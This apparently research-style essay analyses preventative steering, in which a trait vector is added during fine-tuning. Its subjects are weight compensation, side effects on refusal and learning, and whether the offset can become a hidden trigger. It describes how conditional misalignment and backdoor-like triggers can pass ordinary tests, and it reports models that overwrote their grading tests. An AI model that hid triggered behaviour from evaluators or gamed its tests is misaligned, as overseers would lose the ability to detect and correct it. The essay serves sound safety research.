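Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on hallucination data damages refusal, and that much of the offset's effect may come from counteracting this damage. Their plain fine-tuning results support the first claim, since the same Llama model has an attack success rate of 61% after training on hallucination data but only 8% after training on sycophantic data.

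Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on grade-school maths problems substantially reduced safety, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals.

This explanation is compatible with compensation. The s − ε argument also applies to refusal. If the offset supplies only part of the shift away from refusal that the data require, it prevents some of the damage. If it supplies more than the full shift, the deployed model refuses more than it did originally, which would be an overshoot in a behaviour that nobody steered.

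To distinguish these cases, we need the original models' attack success rates, which Tang and colleagues don't report. The 6.3% after steered training looks more like a return to normal than an overshoot, because Li and colleagues measured 4% for the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although they used a different set of harmful requests and no jailbreak.

Testing only harmful requests also can't show whether a model has become too cautious. Li and colleagues found that adding a vector aligned with refusal at inference made Qwen models reject more harmless requests. Tang and colleagues did not test for this, so some of the apparent gain in safety could be a general reluctance to answer.

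Another study raises a problem for the overlap explanation. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found that hallucination and refusal depend partly on the same attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering this model away from hallucination at inference made it less safe, raising attack success on the AdvBench benchmark from 0.8% without steering to 27.9% at a coefficient of −3 and 74.8% at −5. If training with a hallucination offset teaches the weights to subtract a similar vector, the deployed model should refuse less, but Tang and colleagues found that it refuses more.

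The two hallucination vectors may represent different things. Mahmoud and colleagues obtained theirs by training a rank-1 LoRA on incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The persona vector comes from answers in which the model invents facts when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The opposite direction may include a general willingness to decline, which could extend to harmful requests. We could check this by subtracting the persona vector from the original models and measuring refusal. Tang and colleagues subtracted it but measured only hallucination and the coherence of the answers.

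The audit is good evidence that training with a hallucination offset leaves more refusal than plain fine-tuning does, but much weaker evidence that refusal rises above its original level.

### Learning new facts and capital letters

An offset can also interfere with what the developer wants the model to learn. In the experiment with 1,000 new facts, the original model correctly answered about 6% of questions about them. Plain fine-tuning raised this to 93%. Training with the hallucination vector at a coefficient of 1.25, which kept hallucination at its original level, raised it to 79%.

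The offset therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points. Subtracting the vector from the plainly fine-tuned model at inference was much worse, leaving only 37% accuracy when hallucination was reduced to the same level. Some of the lost accuracy may come from questions where the model had learned the fact but declined to give an uncertain answer. The published accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from refusals to guess.

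Grant and colleagues tested a simpler kind of learning by putting every response in the evil dataset in capital letters, so that the data combined a harmful trait with a harmless style. An ideal defence would block the trait without affecting the style. On the questions they used to choose the coefficient, the share of capital letters fell from 99.4% after plain fine-tuning to 50.8% at ε = 2. The table gives results on a second set of questions.

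| ε | Evil score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Up to ε = 1, the offset reduces evil and hardly affects the style. Between ε = 1 and ε = 3, most of the capital letters disappear. On this model, removing nearly all of the evil also removes the style.

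This trade-off varies between models. At the coefficients that Grant and colleagues selected for three other models, between 93% and 99% of letters were still capitals, while evil scores fell from above 90 to 42.0 in Qwen3-4B, 67.6 in Qwen2.5-14B and 49.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding an offset therefore does not always cause a loss of harmless learning, though these models also kept much of the evil behaviour.

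Overlap seems unlikely to explain the lost capitals. The method for extracting the evil vector doesn't involve capitals, so subtracting the vector should have little direct effect on letter case.

### Never learned, or learned but dependent on the offset?

If the deployed model doesn't show a behaviour that the training data demonstrated, the offset may have prevented the weights from learning it, or the weights may have learned it in a form that works only when the offset is present.

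For capital letters, the second explanation looks more plausible at moderate coefficients. Every training response was in capitals, and the evil vector had no obvious way to produce them, so training still pushed the weights strongly towards the style. Inoculation prompting has a similar effect: after training with a single fixed prompt that asked for evil answers and didn't mention capitals, only 2.4% capital letters remained when the prompt was removed. At large coefficients, the first explanation remains possible, because the offset may damage the model's computations enough to slow learning.

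Grant and colleagues don't report how their trained models answer the same questions with the vector restored. If the capital letters return, the model had learned them; otherwise, it probably hadn't. The same comparison would show whether the 14 points of lost accuracy on new facts are recoverable.

Adding a vector can change any model's output, so researchers should also add the same vector to the original model and the plainly fine-tuned one as controls. If capitals return only in the steered model, that would be good evidence that its weights had come to depend on the offset.

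### General knowledge and coherence

Preventative steering has much less effect on general knowledge. The usual test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient rose from 0 to 3, and answers stayed as coherent or became slightly more so. Accuracy also held steady in the new-facts experiment. The large changes in refusal therefore don't come from a general loss of ability.

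But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it can't show whether the model would refuse an ordinary request, write in the style it was taught, or volunteer a fact it has learned. Measuring only MMLU and coherence would have missed every side effect described above.

In a preliminary test from the persona vectors paper, a model was fine-tuned on correct medical answers with the evil vector applied at a coefficient of 3, which was strong enough to eliminate evil when training on faulty medical answers. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.4 for the original model and 68.8 after fine-tuning without steering. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, the same drop as without steering.

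In that case, the wanted learning survived a coefficient at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost most of its capital letters. This may be because correct medical advice is close to what the model already produces, so training had little new behaviour to tie to the offset. However, the result comes from a single informal check, and the coefficients may not be comparable because the two experiments used different data and possibly steered different layers.

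## Could the offset become a hidden trigger?

A trigger, or backdoor, is an input feature that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Because a fixed offset accompanies every training example, the model may learn some behaviour that appears only when the offset is present. Such a model would pass ordinary tests after the developer removed the offset, but the behaviour would return if something else moved the activations in a similar way.

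### Why the behaviour's return proves little

Adding the vector back to see whether the trait returns can't distinguish subtraction from gating, because the trait should return in either case. In the earlier worked example, the original model is at 0 and fitting the data takes a total of 2, so the weights have to contribute 2 − ε while the offset is present. They can make this correction all the time, which is subtraction, or only when they detect the offset, which is gating.

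| Model | ε = 1, offset absent | ε = 1, offset restored | ε = 3, offset absent | ε = 3, offset restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Constant correction | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Gated correction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both trained models go to 2 when the offset returns, because training fitted them to the data under that condition. (A later section describes how a sweep over intermediate doses can tell them apart.)

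The gated model at ε = 1 is worrying because, without the offset, it shows no more of the trait than the original model, but with the offset it shows twice as much as the original does with the same offset. Its weights learned the extra unit of the trait from the data, and that unit appears only when the offset is present. At ε = 3, the gate instead corrects for an offset that was too strong, so restoring the offset produces less of the trait than it would in the original model.

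A strong offset gives no such reassurance about behaviours that it doesn't supply, such as the capital letters discussed earlier.

A fair test therefore has to compare the trained model with the original. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, define the strength of a trigger this way for prompts:

strength = (trained model with trigger − trained model without it) − (original model with trigger − original model without it)

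If the restored vector is the trigger, the constant correction has a strength of 0 at both ε = 1 and ε = 3. The gated correction has a strength of 1 at ε = 1 and −1 at ε = 3. The subtraction is less reliable on real trait scores because they can't go below 0 or above 100.

### Does training reward a model for detecting the offset?

Let z be 1 when the offset is present and 0 when it is absent, and write the weights' contribution as

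b + mwz

Here b is the part of the correction that the model learns in general, w is the part that depends on the offset, and m is how strongly the network initially responds to the offset. In preventative steering z is always 1, so the training loss doesn't determine how the correction is divided between b and w, as in the earlier example with a gain. Training neither rewards nor penalises the model for telling "on" from "off".

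Gradient descent still has to divide the correction somehow. If b and w both start at 0, the gradient on w is m times the gradient on b, and the conditional share of the correction ends up as

m²/(1 + m²)

This share is 1% for m = 0.1, 50% for m = 1 and 80% for m = 2. Some of the learning can therefore become conditional on the offset by accident, because the network already responds strongly to it and it is always present during training. For a weight matrix after the injection, m is roughly the length of the offset divided by the length of the average activation, which agrees with the earlier estimate of how much of the correction remains without the offset. This kind of dependence is gradual and doesn't need a sharp switch.

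The training pressure changes if the offset is present in only some of the examples, because telling "on" from "off" can then lower the loss. Suppose a developer adds the offset to flattering examples, which require a total of 2, and leaves it out of neutral ones, which require 0. The only solution that fits both is b = 0, with the whole remaining correction dependent on the offset.

If the developer instead adds the offset to a random half of the flattering examples, the target is 2 in both halves. The weights then learn b = 2 and cancel the offset whenever it appears. The deployed model has the full trait, so the offset did not protect against it.

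Text experiments show that a little contrast in the training data can be enough to create a hidden trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) study emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*. This is when training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when only 10% of the examples were ordinary, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training context.

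They also trained models on recipes in which only fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to a user who was bored on a road trip. An offset applied only to the harmful examples would mark them at least as consistently as fish did.

### Would any vector protect the model?

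Preventative steering doesn't seem to work only by giving the model a cue, because its effect depends on which vector is used. The random vector that Grant and colleagues tried left 98% of the evil score that plain fine-tuning produces, and a sycophancy vector scaled to the same length left 95%, while the evil vector left 36%. If the vector were only a cue, the model would tie the evil behaviour to whatever vector was present, and removing any of the three would make the behaviour disappear.

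This is good evidence against the idea that the vector acts only as a cue, but I have two reservations. The score after plain fine-tuning is already 92 out of 100, so modest conditional learning might barely show in it. The network may also respond more strongly to the evil vector than to a random one, which would make the evil vector a better cue as well as a better source of the trait. The comparison with the sycophancy vector partly addresses this second concern, since the model uses that direction too.

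The better argument against gating comes from the model, discussed earlier, that was already evil before steered training began. A gate would have left its existing behaviour unchanged, but the model became much less evil.

Riché and colleagues ran a similar control with LoRA adapters instead of vectors. They first train an "inoculation adapter" to show the unwanted trait, then attach it, frozen, while a second LoRA learns from the real training data, and then discard it. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as no adapter in all nine of their setups. But an adapter for an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals, did reduce the unwanted trait in several setups, though less than the correct adapter did. It also reduced the trait they wanted to keep. Riché and colleagues suggest that both traits may have become conditional on the irrelevant adapter. If so, an addition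 inside the network can act as a cue, provided that it is meaningful rather than random.

### The system prompt can act as a trigger

The system prompt, like the offset, stayed constant throughout training. Grant and colleagues trained every model with the prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." and normally tested with the same one. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8. The score after plain fine-tuning fell by only 6.7 points, from 91.7 to about 85, and the score of the model trained with a random vector fell by 5.3 points.

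Part of this difference could come from the scale, because a score near the top may move only slightly even when the underlying change is large. A rough correction is to treat the scores as probabilities and compare the odds. The new system prompt cuts the odds of an evil answer about tenfold in the steered model, from 0.50 to 0.05, but only about twofold after plain fine-tuning, from 11 to 5.7. On this estimate, the evil behavior that remains after preventative steering depends more on the training context than the evil behavior learned through plain fine-tuning does.

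Grant and colleagues conclude that the protection depends partly on the context. A developer who tested this model only with Qwen's default prompt would find almost no evil, while a user whose system prompt matched the one from training would see an evil score of 33. The training prompt is also a far easier trigger to recreate than the offset, because anyone who can set the system prompt can type it. At ε = 9 the problem largely disappears, since hardly any evil remains under either prompt.

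The result doesn't show that the vector acts as a trigger, because the vector was absent from both tests. The dependence on the system prompt may be a side effect of learning less, since a weakly learned trait may appear only in contexts closer to its training context than a strongly learned trait would need.

### Conditional traits under inoculation prompting

Researchers have studied hidden triggers much more thoroughly for inoculation prompting than for preventative steering. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) call a trait conditionalised if it is substantially stronger when the prompt contains a pattern from training than on varied prompts without it. In seven setups, they tested how much of inoculation's apparent success comes from this effect.

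In one setup, researchers trained a model on playful French answers, with a fixed instruction to be playful. They hoped the model would learn to answer in French without becoming playful, but without the instruction it showed little of either trait. Unrelated prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed some traits partly or fully. When the researchers replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rephrasings, the model recovered most of its French and became only slightly more playful.

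In most of the other setups, rephrasing also brought back much of the unwanted trait, which suggests that the fixed wording had caused part of the earlier reduction. The size of the effect varied widely, and in a setup with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise better. Each data point comes from a single training run. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation mainly affects the targeted trait when it works well, and that indiscriminate conditioning is an additional effect that inflates some results.

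Grant and colleagues found less conditioning on irrelevant prompts. In their experiments on evil data in capital letters, neutral instructions and random facts left at least 92% of the evil score. A single fixed prompt that asked for capitals, without mentioning evil, left only 18%, although it left 79% with a different training recipe. A cue therefore seems to work best when it already explains part of the data, because the model may then learn the rest in a form that depends on that cue. An evil vector also explains part of the data, so it could make the capitals depend on it in the same way.

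If an inoculation prompt worked purely as a cue, its protection should disappear when the prompt is present at test time. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some protection remains even then, and that prompts asking for the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did. In an online discussion of the method, a member of the project by Wichers and colleagues offered an explanation closer to subtraction, in which the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so fitting the data doesn't require strengthening the bad behaviour.

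### Related prompts can bring the trait back

A conditional trait is more dangerous if inputs that resemble the original cue can also activate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when given harmless system prompts, such as one describing a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

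Their most extreme example mixes 90 training answers that match Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained on this mix answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most training runs, as long as there was no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, well above the rate without inoculation.

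Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the trained models but brought it back 90% of the time in others. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, did so at substantial rates. The models had evidently learned to respond to the prompt's wording or form as well as its meaning. A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, left a much narrower trigger, activated only by very similar prompts.

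Conditional misalignment also depends on how much the training data differ from what the model would already write. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate confidently wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. Related and opposite prompts then caused no misalignment, but the exact prompt still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. The improvement didn't hold for every model they tried, but in two other models, conditional misalignment increased with the loss on the training data.

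The likely reason is that a prompt that already produces the training answers leaves the weights little to learn, and so little that could come to depend on the prompt. The corresponding case for an offset is ε = s, where the vector supplies the whole shift that the data require. If the offset is much too weak or too strong, the weights have to learn a larger correction, and more of it could come to depend on the vector. No published experiment appears to have tested this for vectors.

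### Did anyone test preventative steering for triggers?

Riché and colleagues did, as part of a comparison between training methods. They wrote system prompts that should not, taken literally, call for the unwanted trait:

- negations of the inoculation prompt, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"
- prompts with the same sentence structure but different content
- harmless prompts that share a keyword, such as one about a philosopher who discusses evil in classical texts
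- prompts from the subject area of the training data, such as one about a shop for adventure sports

The baselines were the results for unrelated prompts and for the original model. In three setups, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the unwanted trait in response to all four kinds of prompt. Models trained with the basic inoculation adapter showed no new triggers. Two variants of the adapter learn to adjust its strength depending on the input. One had a few weak triggers, and the other had several clear ones. This fits the argument about training pressure, because an adapter whose strength varies pushes the model more toward treating contexts differently.

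The extended version of these tests covers five setups and more kinds of prompt, and includes preventative steering with a coefficient of 5. Riché and colleagues state that the conclusions are similar, but they discuss the results for prompts and adapters and draw no separate conclusion about the steering vector. Their general statement is too vague to establish that preventative steering is as free of triggers as the basic adapter.

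Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor search for harmful behaviour in ten-turn conversations. The most effective prompts it found did not make the adapter models more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that such triggers are absent or much reduced. The audit didn't include preventative steering.

### Can ordinary text imitate the offset?

Riché and colleagues argue that a discarded adapter can't act as a trigger because it is no longer there. The same reasoning applies to a vector that has been removed. A prompt has words, sentence structure and a place in the conversation, and users can type something similar by accident. Riché and Warncke suspect that even the special tokens that mark the start and end of a system prompt can become cues. A vector is added directly to the activations at every token position, usually at one layer, so text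 can recreate it only by moving the activations in the same direction.

However, a persona vector comes from differences between texts, so some texts must move activations along it. Because of how researchers compute v, an evil system prompt moves the original model's activations by about 1v on average. Training at ε = 2 adds 2v to whatever the text contributes, so an average evil answer produces a shift about half the size of the offset. At ε = 9, the shift would be only about a ninth of the offset. A large offset should therefore be harder to reproduce with text alone, though the model should also learn to detect it more easily.

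Training may also have changed where the model starts along v. Grant and colleagues measured the activations of their trained models without any vector or prompt added. Compared with the original model, the average projection on the evil vector was 7.0 lower after preventative steering, 5.7 higher after plain fine-tuning and 2.2 higher after inoculation prompting. A text therefore has to shift the steered model's activations further than the original model's to reach the same level along v.

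Text could still imitate the offset despite these averages, because individual tokens can lie much further along v than the average answer does. Since the offset never varies in training, training doesn't determine how much of it a gate would need to open. If half were enough at ε = 2, an ordinary evil instruction could open the gate. An exact imitation is less likely, because text that moves activations along v also moves them in many other directions. The offset is also equally strong on every token, including the user's own words, which text would have to match.

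Inputs that openly ask for the trait are the most likely to come close, but they are hardly hidden triggers, and they can work without any gate. Riché and colleagues found that direct requests still elicited the unwanted trait after inoculation with prompts or adapters, and to a smaller extent after training on clean data. A more troubling trigger would be a harmless text that happens to move activations far along v, such as a long discussion of cruelty in a novel. No published study appears to have measured how far such texts move a steered model's activations, or whether its behaviour changes suddenly as they move.

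Steering the deployed model with a similar vector, or fine-tuning it again, could recreate the offset more faithfully than text could. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector to a model's activations, even on unrelated text. If that vector pointed along v, it would act at every token, as the original offset did. A gated behaviour could then return in ordinary conversations, even if the developer's tests before the second round of fine-tuning had found nothing wrong.

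## What makes compensation weaker, and can it be prevented?

Compensation should be weak if the training data don't conflict with the offset's effects, if the offset keeps changing sign, or if the training objective doesn't depend on it. Deleting a direction from the activations, instead of adding a vector, may also weaken compensation. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments without a fixed offset, and nobody appears to have tested most of the possible remedies. Preventative steering relies on compensation for much of its effect, so weakening it isn't always an improvement.

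### Do the training data oppose the intervention?

Glass and colleagues edited the weights of chat models to stop them refusing, but the models regained much of their tendency to refuse after fine-tuning on data that included a few refusals. The refusal rates of edited and unedited models were 84 percentage points apart before fine-tuning and 33 points apart afterwards, so training closed about 60% of the gap.

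The edit for shorter answers, which the training data rarely contradicted, mostly lasted. In the three Llama models, answers stayed as short as before fine-tuning or became shorter. But in SOLAR-10.7B, the average answer grew from 72 tokens to 128, about the same as before the edit, so contradiction from the data can't fully explain which edits last. Glass and colleagues did not test how much contradiction it takes to undo an edit, which they could have done by varying the share of refusals in the training data.

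Training never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit, but it changed the edited matrices about three times as much along the steering direction as along a random one. In the Llama models, where the edit removed the refusal direction completely, the retrained weights wrote along that direction in response to different inputs than the original weights had. The models evidently recovered refusal by new routes, which Glass and colleagues did not trace.

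These results apply only partly to fixed offsets. Reversing such an edit requires matching changes to the output matrices of many layers, while cancelling an offset requires one roughly constant vector. Gradient descent may therefore cancel offsets at their source more often than it reverses edits.

The edit is also permanent, so a model that works around it regains its old behaviour. If a developer undid the edit after fine-tuning, the workaround would remain, and the model might refuse more than it did originally. Removing an offset has this effect wherever the correction is in the network, unless the correction works only when the offset is present.

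### Does the offset stay the same?

Cancelling is easiest when one correction fits every batch. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) trained a model under steering with no constant part. They wanted to make Llama-2-7b-chat resist jailbreaks by steering it in use, without making its ordinary answers worse.

In their method, KL-then-steer, 87.5% of training batches get a steering vector for some undesirable concept, and the rest get none. The vector is multiplied by a random number that is as likely to be negative as positive. The model learns to match the original, unsteered model's next-token probabilities on ordinary chat requests. The loss is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

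After about 13,000 updates, Stickland and colleagues tested the model with steering switched off:

| Measure | Original model | After KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (quality of answers, out of 10) | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Successful attacks that begin the model's answer for it | 92% | 90% |
| Questions answered as the user suggested | 71% | 68% |

If this training had used one vector with a fixed sign, the model would probably have learned to compensate, since cancelling the vector would have been the most direct way to lower the loss. Removing the vector should then have caused an overshoot. No overshoot appeared, which suggests that varying the sign helps limit compensation, though the unsteered batches may have helped too.

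In an appendix, the model scored 6.44 on MT-Bench when trained without unsteered batches and 6.63 when trained with them. With a wider range of concepts, the scores were 6.44 and 6.49. Stickland and colleagues think that unsteered batches keep the model from specialising too much in steered activations. These differences are small for a test with 80 questions, and the appendix has no jailbreak rates for the same runs. Still, a model trained only with steering worked nearly as well without it as the original model did.

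Preventative steering can't simply adopt random signs, because an offset that averages zero supplies none of the trait on average. A developer could instead vary the coefficient around a positive average. In the earlier example with a bias b and a gain w, the average loss then becomes

½(b + ε̄w − s)² + ½w² · Var(ε)

where ε̄ is the average coefficient and Var(ε) is its variance. The first term is the loss for a fixed offset of size ε̄, so the pressure to cancel the average remains. The second term shrinks as the gain falls. Both terms are zero at w = 0 and b = s, where the network ignores the offset and the weights have learned the whole trait. Varying the coefficient can therefore prevent overshoot, but with enough training it may also remove the protection.

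It is uncertain how far a real model would go in this direction. The KL-then-steer model still responded to a vector against sycophancy that was not used in its training. That vector cut the share of questions the model answered as the user suggested from 68% to 35%. Stickland and colleagues suggest that steering still worked on jailbreaks because they trained the model only on ordinary requests.

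### Does reinforcement learning give a reason to cancel?

In supervised fine-tuning, an offset that makes the model's predictions worse always raises the loss. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model's answers more likely when they score above average. If the offset changes the tone of the answers but not their scores, the scores create no systematic pressure to cancel it. The weights could probably learn to cancel it if doing so raised the scores, since Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train constant vectors that added only 0.0016% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model.

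Many setups also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before training. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient β. If the developer steers the model but not the reference, the offset itself raises the penalty, and cancelling the offset lowers it again. Suppose that the reward rises by g for each unit of the trait. In a version with one number, training then maximises

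g(b + ε) − ½β(b + ε)²

and the bias ends at b = g/β − ε. If the reward is indifferent to the trait (g = 0), the bias ends at −ε, which is full compensation, however small β is. A small β only slows this down. With β = 0.001, the value that Glass and colleagues used, and a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent completes about 4% of the shift in 400 steps. Optimisers that rescale the gradients could be much faster.

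A developer could remove this pressure by adding the same offset to the reference model. The bias would then end at g/β, as it would without any offset. This would avoid overshoot, but the model would keep everything it learned from the reward, so the offset would no longer protect it.

Few experiments steer a model during reinforcement learning, and none appears to apply a constant trait vector throughout. Chen and colleagues steer only for groups of answers that all received the same score and so gave the model nothing to learn from.

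*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) deletes a direction instead. Wu and Tang trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that determined their scores. After ordinary training, Phi-4-mini exploited this on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. Wu and Tang then extracted a direction for taking shortcuts and removed its positive component whenever the models generated answers in training. This lowered exploitation to 72.3% and 53.4%. Using the same direction to lower the reward of suspicious answers worked much better, reducing exploitation to 24.9% and 15.1%.

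They attribute the weaker result to the weights still being able to learn to bypass the blocked direction. This would be a form of compensation, though they did not show how the weights do it. An overshoot would have produced more exploitation than ordinary training does. Llama-3.2-3B's exploitation rate had room to rise, but it fell. However, the suppression was applied while the models wrote their answers. If it was not also applied when the weight updates were computed, gradient descent had nothing to cancel. It's also unclear whether the suppression was still active during testing.

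The edits by Glass and colleagues survived reinforcement learning almost completely. The refusal rate rose only from 6% to 7%, and answers stayed about as short. But these runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the supervised runs and fewer than half as many updates, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. The KL penalty also favoured keeping the edit if its reference was the edited model, as is usual when training starts from that model.

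Where the penalty applies may also matter. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a KL penalty on the prompt tokens but not the answers. This penalty kept exploitation below 3% on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%. The method doesn't add an offset during training. If a developer added one at every token but not to the reference model, the penalty would again push the model to cancel it, because the offset also changes the model's predictions on the prompt.

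### Deleting a direction instead of adding a vector

Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes chosen directions from the activations during training only. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause. In their most effective version, they compared activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, chose the main directions of change that seemed to represent misaligned concepts, and deleted those directions while fine-tuning the original model again. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions became 18 times rarer in a Qwen model and 6 times rarer in a Mistral model. Deleting random directions helped less.

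If u is a direction of length 1, the method replaces h by

h̃ = h − u(uᵀh)

The gradient passes back through an added offset unchanged, so the earlier layers can learn to subtract the offset. Deletion removes the gradient's component along u, so the earlier layers get no training signal along u through that point. Anything they wrote along u would be deleted there anyway.

Later layers can still adapt to the deletion. They may rebuild the concept from other directions, which kh4dien and colleagues list among the method's limitations. They may also adapt to a missing average. If the activations average m along u, deletion subtracts the constant vector m·u along with everything else in that direction, and that constant is itself a fixed offset.

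Anthropic suggested that deletion prevents evil and sycophancy because the original model's activations are negative along those directions. Setting them to zero therefore pushes the model towards the trait, as preventative steering does. The method's developers then tested the effects of changing the forward pass and blocking the gradient separately. When they deleted the directions in the forward pass but let the gradient through, one model did almost as well as with the full method, while the other became as misaligned as after ordinary fine-tuning. In the second model, blocking only the gradient recovered most of the benefit. They leave open why a different effect dominates in each model.

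One possible reason is that training the forward-only version keeps pushing the earlier layers along u, because the deletion removes their contribution before it can affect the loss. With a fixed offset, the push fades as the weights cancel the offset. In the forward-only version, the earlier layers may keep drifting along u, and the drift would appear once the deletion stops. Whether this helps would depend on whether the push points away from misalignment or towards it.

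Blocking the gradient requires the developer to know in advance which directions fine-tuning would change. But preventative steering may work even with a vector that fine-tuning would never have found, as long as adding the vector produces similar behaviour.

### Which remedies are worth trying?

The one-number model roughly estimates the effects of several remedies. The table starts from a run that has converged at ε = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1, except where the remedy applies from the beginning. Its values give the deployed model's position relative to the original, so a negative number is an overshoot and a positive one is leftover trait.

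| Remedy | Neutral data (s = 0) | Flattering data (s = 2) | Tested with a fixed offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −1 | Yes |
| Coefficient equal to s | 0 | 0 | Partly |
| Taper to zero over 100 steps | −0.3 | 1.7 | No |
| No offset in a random 12.5% of batches | −2.6 | −0.6 | No |
| 12.5% of batches unsteered, matching the original model | −2.6 | −0.9 | No |
| Ten final steps without the offset, same data | −1.0 | 1.0 | No |

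Setting the coefficient near the value that minimizes loss is the easiest remedy, because a developer can find that value before any training. It also has the most evidence, but it gives weaker protection. Grant and colleagues removed nearly all of the evil trait only at a coefficient far above the minimum, where the weights compensate for the offset.

A developer who wants to prevent an evil trait may therefore prefer strong compensation, while one adding a wanted trait has good reason to stay near the minimum. In either case, a sweep over coefficients should also test refusal, because Tang and colleagues found that the usual checks can miss large changes in it.

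**Tapering and random omission** both shift the two columns of the table by equal amounts on the same data, so in this model they achieve nothing that a smaller coefficient wouldn't. A real network might benefit more, because its later layers would also train on activations without the offset. Tapering has to happen while the learning rate is still high. If the learning rate falls to zero by the end of training, as it did for Grant and colleagues, a late taper changes little. Random omission also pushes training towards behaviour that depends on the offset, which could create the hidden trigger discussed earlier.

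**Unsteered batches that match the original model.** These look more promising because they pull the deployed model towards its original behaviour from either side. If a share q of the batches are unsteered neutral texts with the original model's predictions as the target, the bias ends at

(1 − q)(s − ε)

Overshoot and leftover trait both shrink, but only by an eighth when q is 12.5%. LoRA keeps the overhead modest, because switching off the trained matrices gives the original model's predictions without a second copy in memory. KL-then-steer shows that such batches are practical, but it combined them with random signs. With a fixed offset, the batches could also create a trigger.

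**Frozen earlier layers.** If the developer trains only the layers after the injection, the earlier ones can't learn to subtract the offset. The later layers can still cancel it, although part of their correction should disappear when the offset is removed. Freezing the earlier layers leaves less capacity for learning the task. It probably also gives less protection, because the experiments on already evil models suggest that the earlier layers do much of the subtracting. A milder version would keep every layer trainable and block only the gradient's component along v at the injection point. The results on concept ablation make this plausible, but nobody appears to have tried either version with a fixed offset.

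**A final phase without the offset** is the most direct way to correct an overshoot, but also the riskiest if the trait is unwanted. In the flattering example, the model passes its original level of the trait after four steps and has about half of the trait after ten. Neutral data would avoid this, but they might have to be very clean. In the experiments by Glass and colleagues, roughly one refusal per thousand examples brought back most of a suppressed behaviour. Those models had learned to refuse long before the edit, so a trait that the original model never had might appear more slowly.

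## What experiments would detect compensation?

To detect compensation, researchers need to train one model with the offset and another on the same data without it, then test both models with the offset off and on. Published experiments include most of these steps, but none appears to combine them on a trait with plenty of room to rise or fall. A small team could run this experiment, since Grant and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one H100 graphics processor for each training run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

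### Three models, each tested twice

Response length is a good first trait to test because a program can measure it and it can change in either direction. The team can extract the vector with the persona-vector method, using one instruction to be thorough and another to be brief. The edit for shorter answers by Glass and colleagues suggests that a direction in activation space can control length.

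In this invented example, the original model writes 200 words on average, and adding the offset raises this to 280. The team fine-tunes the model on neutral data, once without the offset and once with it. The table's last two rows show two possible results for the model trained with the offset.

| Model | Words, vector off | Words, vector on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 280 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 200 | 280 |
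| Trained with offset, if nothing compensates | 200 | 280 |
| Trained with offset, if the weights subtract all of it | 120 | 200 |

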